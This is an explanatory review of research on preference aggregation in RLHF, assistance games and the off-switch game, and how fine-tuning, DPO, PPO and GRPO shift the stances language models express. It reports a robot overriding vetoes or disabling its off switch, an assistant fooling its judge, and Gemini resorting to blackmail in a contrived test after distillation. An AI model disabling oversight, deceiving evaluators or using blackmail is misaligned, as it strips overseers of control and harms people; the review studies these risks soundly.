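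They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had picked the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. The model had no information about which half a comparison came from. The answers themselves could explain a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for one trained on both, so the method did detect the conflict.

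They also checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The distributional model in this table is a version that gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
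| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, judged by the bottom 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model on its own was worse than the standard one on both measures. The improvement came from scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises anything that some judges strongly dislike. That makes sense for jailbreaks, but it would be a mistake for the Pell Grant, because the low end would represent the students who found the information annoying, and the large benefit to the others wouldn't count.

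Fitting a separate reward for each group would preserve that benefit. The developer could then personalise the assistant, or train one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. But somebody has to decide which groups count, and the data have to record which group each judge belongs to. Gölz and colleagues point out that if judges are anonymous and provide only one comparison each, they cannot be sorted into groups afterwards. Rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because a group of hurried judges would make noisier choices and so appear to care less about everything.

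*Hidden Consensus* raises a different concern, that several answers to the same prompt may be acceptable. A judge who would be happy with either of two answers still has to pick one, and even a method that accounts for disagreement can train the model towards a single answer.

### Reasons to mislead the learner

If a reward is the result of a vote, people may gain by voting dishonestly. In the five-person example, blue loses to red even though three people like blue best. If two of those three claim to prefer green to red, red's total falls from 7 to 5 and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this weakness of Borda count carries over to RLHF, so annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

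People can mislead a learner with demonstrations too. Suppose a thermostat learns by averaging the temperatures that two flatmates choose. One wants 24 degrees and the other wants 20. If the first sets it to 24, the second can get an average of 20 by setting it to 16. The first can respond by choosing a temperature above 24, and both may end up at the limits of the dial.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* tests a similar strategy against maximum entropy IRL. Two simulated people each showed a robot one path through a small grid, and the robot inferred a single reward from both. An algorithm searched for the path that would benefit the second person most, counting both the demonstration and the robot's later actions. When the two people wanted similar things, the best path was the honest one. When the first person cared only about a feature that the second didn't value, the best path the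 algorithm found was misleading. The experiment shows that people can have an incentive to mislead the robot, but not how often real people would do so.

Methods that remove this incentive can have serious drawbacks. The paper applies a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, any deterministic method that gives each person a best strategy regardless of what the others do must either limit the robot to two possible courses of behaviour or let one person decide.

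The theorem doesn't apply when giving a misleading demonstration leaves a person sufficiently worse off. Someone who demonstrates by using the robot has to live with the result during the demonstration. Suppose an honest demonstration is worth 1 to a person while it lasts and leads to robot behaviour worth 0.6, while a misleading one is worth 0.7 and leads to behaviour worth 0.8. Misleading the robot then benefits the person only if the demonstration period has less than 40% of the total weight. This protection is weaker for the comparisons used to train language models, because a judge who picks an answer doesn't have to live with it.

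*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses two remedies for lying. One, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, takes the median of separate reward estimates. This makes lying almost useless, because an extreme report moves a median much less than an average. The other, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and does what they want. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if they are picked. But red and blue would then win 40% and 60% of the time, and a compromise that everyone ranked second would never win.

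## Adopting a person's reward or helping that person

A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning can infer that coffee has a high reward for them. If the robot adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that a robot's objective should instead always be to maximise the person's reward, and that it should get better at this as it learns what that reward is.

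They also identify a problem that is harder to fix, which is that IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would point out where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does.

### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. At the start, a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the person wants, takes a value from a distribution that both players know. The person observes $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. At each step both players see the state $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and both receive the same reward. Their shared aim is to maximise

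$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Teaching and asking questions are worthwhile because a robot that knows more about $\theta$ can earn more reward for both players, even though the formula has no term for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person who values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. Suppose the robot expects the person to choose this way and initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing two staples, it estimates $\theta$ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes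 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. When the person and robot use the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

They also simulated a robot that learned from a path across a grid using maximum entropy IRL. Across 500 different rewards, the robot behaved better after seeing paths chosen to teach than after seeing paths chosen to collect the most reward. In one example, the reward-maximising demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator visited both good areas.

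### Learning before acting, or while acting

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that an assistant playing this game can serve people better than a system that learns a reward and then maximises it. One reason follows from a theorem in the original paper, which shows that once a robot can learn nothing more about $\theta$, its best policy is to maximise the average reward under its beliefs. Its remaining uncertainty then gives it no reason to ask.

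Suppose a drinks machine assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting tea and 30% to their wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A machine that has finished learning will serve tea, for an average of 0.7. If asking subtracts 0.1, a machine that can still ask will average 0.9. It can also boil the water before its owner wakes up, since both drinks need it, and ask later. If the probability of tea were 95%, serving it straight away would average 0.95, which is better than asking.

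A system with a separate learning stage can ask questions too, but it has to choose them before it knows which decisions it will face. For example, it might ask which milk its owner prefers even if there is only one kind in the house.

### What a veto is worth

A robot is tidying a room and finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants the box gone and a 40% chance that the owner wants to keep it. Throwing the box out is worth +10 in the first case and −10 in the second, so throwing it out at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and waits, an owner who knows what they want will allow it if they want the box gone and stop it if they want to keep it, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

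Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this choice in general. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Let $U$ be the act's unknown worth to the person. If the person always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\Big\}$$

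For the letters, the two terms are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The veto is valuable because it depends on $U$. If a coin flip decided whether the robot could continue, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to throw the box out at once.

People also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ in either case, waiting is worth $6 - 10\epsilon$. The table compares this robot with one that is 90% sure the owner wants the box gone.

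| Owner's error rate | Waiting, if the robot is 60% sure | Waiting, if the robot is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| *Acting at once* | *2.0* | *8.0* |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, waiting is better only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

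$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the act go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the act gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on $U$. The second term is what the robot would lose if the same number of vetoes came at random.

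The robot's prior matters as much as the person's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit the usual assumption that both players know the distribution from which Nature draws the act's worth. In practice, the robot's distribution may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that the owner wants the box gone is 60%, the robot believes it is 95%, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates an average of 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts. The true averages are 2 for acting and 5 for waiting.

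Too much doubt also reduces the value a robot produces, though by less in this example. If the true chance is 99% and the robot believes it is 60%, it will wait and average 8.9 instead of 9.8. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot generated the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more options. Designers therefore can't make a robot safe and useful just by making it very unsure.

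### Whether deference lasts

The robot has less reason to wait as it learns. At 99% confidence, the robot with the letters will overrule any owner who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and argue that it is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their argument works when the robot's confidence is justified. But the owner most needs the switch when the robot is confident and wrong, and such a robot will treat a veto as the owner's mistake. If its prior assigns zero probability to the owner wanting the letters, no number of vetoes will change that estimate.

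Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which is that the robot may have sources of information besides the person. Suppose it could disable its switch, read the owner's diary and learn for certain whether they want the letters. That would be worth 6, while waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The theorem covers only a single decision in which the person is the robot's one source of information.

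CHAI (2020), the Berkeley research centre behind much of this work, describes a design in which machines have no fixed, known objective and keep receiving information about preferences while they operate. It says that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions". Continued learning helps with wishes that change or that the robot hasn't yet encountered, but not if the robot misreads the new information in the same way as the old.

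A more basic objection is that people don't know their own rewards. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, by a former CHAI intern, gives the example of not knowing whether you like durian until you try it. The intern's project let the person learn their own tastes while the robot watched. This made the robot's problem much harder, because it had to track what the person believed about their reward as well as the reward itself. Even this version assumes the person has a fixed reward to discover, which is less clear when someone is choosing a career than when they are trying durian.

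*AvE* (2020) trains an assistant to increase the person's ability to control their surroundings. This helps with many possible goals, so the assistant doesn't have to infer which ones the person has. Such an assistant would keep the letters even if the owner had wanted them gone for years, because throwing them out removes an option. It needs to know less about the person, but is somewhat less useful as a result.

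### A written reward as evidence

The same approach can apply to rewards that engineers write by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and others developed it in *Inverse Reward Design*, one of the papers that Hadfield-Menell discusses in a podcast interview with AXRP (2021). Instead of taking a written reward $\tilde r$ literally, the robot treats it as evidence about the reward $r^*$ that the designer intended. It assumes that the designer chose $\tilde r$ because it led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, $\tilde M$:

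$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\tau) \mid \tau \sim \pi_{\tilde r,\tilde M}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde r,\tilde M}$ is the policy that optimises the written reward in those environments, and $\tau$ is the resulting behaviour. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to a designer's choice among rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over $r^*$.

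Suppose a designer tests a delivery cart in a garden with paths and a lawn, and writes a reward of −1 per metre of path and −3 per metre of lawn. The cart then moves to a garden with a pond, and the reward has no term for ponds. Going round the pond takes 6 metres of path and scores −6. Going through it takes 2 metres of path and scores −2, so a cart that takes the reward literally drives into the pond.

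The test garden had no pond, so under inverse reward design the designer's choice is equally consistent with an intended pond reward of 0 or −20. The cart therefore relies on its prior. If the prior makes the two equally likely, driving through the pond has an expected reward of −12 and the cart goes round. If it gives −20 only a 10% chance, the expected reward is −4 and the cart drives through. A cart that plans for the worst plausible reward would go round in either case, but it might also refuse to cross a new doormat. The method also requires knowing which environments the designer had in mind, and designers may not have written these down.

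### Literal and pedagogic people

If people are teaching, a robot can learn more by assuming that they are. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when this assumption is wrong. A literal person simply pursues their reward, and a literal robot assumes that people do so. A pedagogic person chooses actions to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people do this.

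In their example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and has to learn whether walking on grass is too. If grass is fine, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass isn't fine, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone on the pavement. It puts the chance that grass is fine at one in three if it assumes the person is literal, and at zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If it assumes a literal person is pedagogic, it therefore becomes certain on weak evidence.

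Milli and Dragan prove that misreading a literal person as pedagogic is never better than misreading a pedagogic person as literal, in any game where both players have the same payoff. Write $U(H,R)$ for the payoff, with $L$ for literal and $P$ for pedagogic. Then

$$U(P,P) \ge U(P,L) \ge U(L,L) \ge U(L,P)$$

The first and third inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the type of person it is designed for. The second holds because pedagogic people do at least as well with a literal robot as literal people do. Despite this ranking, a pedagogic robot may still be the better one to build if nearly everyone is pedagogic.

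They then tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also receive the points the learner earned. The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal one with the first group, as the theory suggests. It also did slightly worse with the people who were trying to teach, but this difference was not statistically significant.

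Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. In a simulation with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

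Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring why they do it. In their example, the better model matches the observed behaviour exactly, but the robot's prior gives two goals equal probability when one is rarer. The worse model happens to offset this error. Improving one part of a robot's model can therefore make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

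### Building houses without seeing the plan

For years, researchers solved only tiny assistance games, most with about ten possible rewards or fewer. The post-mortem gives the difficulty of solving larger ones as one reason why the approach never caught on and why RLHF had become the default by 2022. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger game, set in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from an outline, and an assistant helps without seeing the outline. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

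PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build a house when it knew the plan, but as an assistant it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned that placing blocks lost points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a bonus for correct blocks got it to build 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only its own actions could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from acting to earn the points itself.

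AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do:

1. A neural network reads the history of both players' actions and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and estimate which would help most.
3. Training adjusts the network towards the moves the search preferred, and towards the goals and human actions that actually occurred.

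Training also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Models that assumed near-rational behaviour finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. The best model that only imitated the recorded actions finished 41%, because its small errors added up. Combining imitation with planning raised this to 75%, and they trained the final assistant with this combined model.

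They compared it with two assistants trained in ways modelled on how companies train language models. One learned to predict the builder's actions, like a code autocomplete tool. The other was the same model, fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
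| Prediction, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These results are from simulated builders. In a study with 16 real people, each person built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the other wrong ones.

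The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to help with goals it has never seen. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current training methods. The fine-tuned assistant had at most a few hours of expert play to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated builder for as long as its designers wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test RLHF, because it is hard to judge a single step left or right on its own. And a house has an exact plan that the builder can see, so the study doesn't address the objection that people don't know their own rewards.

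They propose a version for language models in which a simulated user has a hidden task, the assistant chats with the user, and another model judges whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to fool the user, since the user's approval wouldn't determine the score. It could still gain by fooling the judge. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, but only for goals someone can write as tests.

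Newer work has extended the theory. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) model software interfaces as a passive task that the user controls and an active assistant that rearranges it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly while the person's preferences change. Even with ten preferences and five actions each, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies, so trying them all is impractical. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the pair earns on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

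The 63% is a worst case, and many real tasks should be easier. The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after each round. It also requires the person to follow an algorithm that changes strategy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up, and someone using a robot at home is unlikely to follow one.

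## How training methods change the values language models express

The theory of training objectives describes the best policy each objective could reach. A real training run stops after a limited number of steps, and its result also depends on the starting model. Researchers have therefore trained copies of the same language model with different methods and compared the opinions the copies express.

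### Example answers set the starting opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked these opinions throughout training. They began with four base models, which have learned only to predict text: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries.

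At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's measured value on topic $T$ is the average of these probabilities:

$$v_{\theta}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

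where $x$ is a question and $y$ an answer. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during training, the drift is 0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another language model, chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time, so the labels seem to describe the text fairly well.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed stances early and strongly. Training the smaller Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability neared its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

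The difference follows from the log loss, which favours matching the proportions in the data. Of the WildChat examples on these topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Engineers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the effect on the models' opinions is unintended. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, Bhatia and colleagues found that 62% were refusals to take a position and only 38% discussed both sides.

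Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, they took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They compared these with the production models on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which a model could cheat. The results were very similar, which the researchers had not expected. They warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

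### Why ordinary comparisons change little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on two popular datasets of human or AI preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three methods. One was standard RLHF, using the PPO algorithm. The second was DPO. The third, simple preference optimization (SimPO), drops the reference model and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

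where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ a target margin.

They conclude that this stage causes little or no drift. Most of their results support this, such as a rise of 0.02 in support for immigration after DPO on UltraFeedback. But support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is not much less than some effects of fine-tuning.

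One would expect small drifts from these data. All three methods learn from the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer, and in these datasets the two answers usually take the same side and differ more in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration and the chosen one is better organised, a model can reduce the loss by writing better-organised answers. Making both answers equally more supportive of immigration would not change the difference between them.

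To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answers labelled as chosen, and others with the labels reversed. The table shows how much this training changed the probability of the favoured stance in the smaller Llama, which had already been trained on WildChat.

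| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO can therefore change a model's stance a lot when the pairs differ in stance. Bhatia and colleagues add that it moves a model only partway towards a position the model rarely took before, such as opposition to immigration. (They describe the 0.46 as a rise in support in their text, but list it as a rise in opposition in their full results.) The other topics don't fit this account, since DPO moved the model further towards opposing abortion and climate action than towards supporting them.

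### How much of the difference comes from the loss

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, but this can't be the whole explanation. PPO with a KL penalty and DPO have the same best policy when the model is flexible enough. The penalty's weight was also lower for PPO (0.05) than for DPO (0.1), so PPO should have been free to move further from the starting model.

One likely reason is that PPO learns from answers the model writes itself. A model that almost never opposes abortion gives the reward model almost no opposing answers to reward. DPO instead trains directly on opposing answers that another model wrote. But PPO also failed to increase support for immigration, which the fine-tuned model already expressed quite often.

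The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter more. It was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues took these settings from recommended practice, so the table is a fair comparison of typical recipes but weaker evidence about the losses themselves.

The same caution applies to Bhatia and colleagues' suggestion that SimPO's training signal fades once the chosen answer is ahead by the margin $\gamma$. A pair that has just reached the margin still has half of its maximum weight in training, and changing $\gamma$ made little difference in their tests.

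They also write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point, but the loss implies the opposite. With the kettle answers, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 moved the best policy much further from the reference model.

It is also uncertain whether PPO reliably preserves the stances a model learned in fine-tuning. For models that started from Alpaca, the paper lists larger shifts for PPO than for DPO on several topics. On immigration, for example, the shift towards opposition is 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for DPO. However, the paper gives identical shifts for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set is presumably a mistake. If the figures are right for either model, PPO can sometimes override fine-tuning.

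### When the training data disagree

Real datasets contain a mixture of opinions, so it matters whether a model reproduces the mixture or exaggerates it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* with questions from US opinion surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, university graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed.

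For each pair of groups, they built 11 datasets, with the share of answers from the first group ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Each training question appeared in 25 wordings. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All training began with supervised fine-tuning, and some models then went through DPO, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order.

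GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares a model's answers with each other. Here the model answered each prompt eight times, and each answer got the score

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Each time a prompt came up, Liu and colleagues picked one group at random, in proportion to the mixture, and rewarded only answers that matched that group's.

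They then measured how often each model sided with the first group, excluding answers that matched neither group. For example, when 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama sided with Democrats 72% of the time after fine-tuning. They call the extra 12 points amplification. The table averages their results over the three models and three pairs of groups. The earlier stages of each path were trained on balanced data.

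| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, models usually exaggerated the majority view. On other questions, they still moved towards it, but by less than the training mixture would suggest.

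The reason for the amplification differs between methods. For fine-tuning, much of it may come from the measurement, because Liu and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer. A model that matched a 60/40 mixture exactly, giving the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question, would therefore be recorded as giving that answer every time.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank, most of all for fine-tuning, but it didn't disappear. The remaining amplification doesn't prove that the models exaggerated their data, because the survey groups often gave similar answers. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options, and a model is trained on a dataset where 60% of the answers are that option. If the model reproduces the dataset exactly, it favours the option more than Democrats do, so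 it gets the highest possible score for siding with Democrats.

DPO exaggerates majority preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in these experiments, a 60% majority multiplies the starting odds of the majority answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the two answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives the majority answer 98% of the time.

The weak amplification after GRPO is more surprising, because its average reward is highest when the model always gives the majority answer. But training can stall before that happens. If the model chooses the same option in all eight answers, they all get the same reward, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues found that DPO left models very confident in their answers, which would explain why GRPO had the least effect when it came after DPO. More samples or longer training might therefore produce more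 amplification.

Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering brought their choices much closer to the mixture, but the models still moved towards whichever group supplied more of the training answers.

### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove preferences that a model had already learned. They started with versions of Llama trained on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, then trained them again on new mixtures.

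A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version of the model close to balance, because the log loss depends on how well the model fits the new data and includes no penalty for changing the opinions it previously expressed.

DPO needed more opposing data. When the verdicts are evenly split, its loss is lowest if the model doesn't change, so a balanced dataset preserves the existing preference. If a model gives the Democratic answer one time in a thousand, its log-odds have to rise by 6.9 to reach an even split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this takes a dataset in which 67% of the verdicts are Democratic. In the experiment, a model that had been trained only on Republican answers became balanced when 70% of the verdicts were Democratic.

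GRPO couldn't rebalance that model at all. The model still sided with Republicans after GRPO training that rewarded only Democratic answers. If a model gives the Democratic answer once in a thousand times, the chance of that answer appearing in any of its eight attempts is less than 1%, so there is almost never a Democratic answer to reward.

The paths that combined DPO and GRPO preserved more of the starting preference. With DPO first, four of the 11 versions of Llama, five of Qwen and eight of OLMo never reached balance. This path also produced the least amplification. Both results could have occurred because the last stage of training did little to change the model. This path would be the hardest to correct, though someone looking only at the amplification scores might choose it as the fairest.

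### Opinions that pass through unrelated answers

Companies often train a new model on answers from an existing one, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether this passes on the existing model's opinions even when the answers are unrelated to those opinions. They had pairs of Llama models that favoured opposite groups each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller "student" models on the answers from these "teachers". On average, the students sided more with the group their teacher favoured, including on survey questions not used to train the teacher.

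The log loss rewards a student for matching any pattern in its teacher's answers, whether or not the pattern is relevant to the task. Such a pattern may be as simple as a preference for one position in a list of options. On one test with two options, the teachers chose the first between 13% and 95% of the time, although it was correct about half the time. A student that copied this habit could wrongly appear to have picked up an opinion. Position preference can't easily explain the whole effect, because the effect also occurred with mathematics answers written out in full.

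Large models show similar effects. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, traced two traits of Gemini to the answers used in fine-tuning. Gemini doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's dataset. The model acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when it learned from the dataset's original answers.

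The model's tendency to blackmail seemed to depend on 540 role-play prompts. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the original answers removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Replacement gives the model examples of different behaviour, while deletion only removes terms from the loss, so the model still generalises from Gemini's other answers.

The source of the example answers complicates the finding that fine-tuning determines Gemini's safety properties. The answers may come from a teacher model that acquired its habits through reinforcement learning, in which case fine-tuning could be passing on what the teacher learned. Such chains are now common. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes recent pipelines in which developers train several specialist teachers with reinforcement learning and distil them into one final model.

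### What a stance can show about values

These experiments can show that a change in training changes what a model writes, because the researchers kept the rest of the process fixed. Showing that the model's values have changed in any deeper sense requires more evidence.

The first difficulty is knowing what a label measures. For questions about family, GPT-4o judged whether an answer supported "family and relationship values". The training answers on the "oppose" side defended traditional families against other lifestyles, but someone who defends traditional marriage would also say they support family values. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smaller Llama on these answers with DPO, measured opposition and support both rose, by 0.20 and 0.18 respectively.

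Multiple-choice questions can also give misleading results. Before any fine-tuning, the base models in Liu and colleagues' study chose the first option at least 95% of the time, whatever it was. Taken literally, those answers would look like political opinions, so Liu and colleagues sensibly left them out.

Two models can also express the same opinions but react very differently to later changes. Liu and colleagues compared models that ended up siding with Democrats. They halved the changes that the last stage of training had made to each model and counted how many Democratic answers became Republican. The share was 1% for two-stage models that had favoured Democrats from the start and 59% for those that had first learned to favour Republicans, a difference that didn't show up in the final survey scores.

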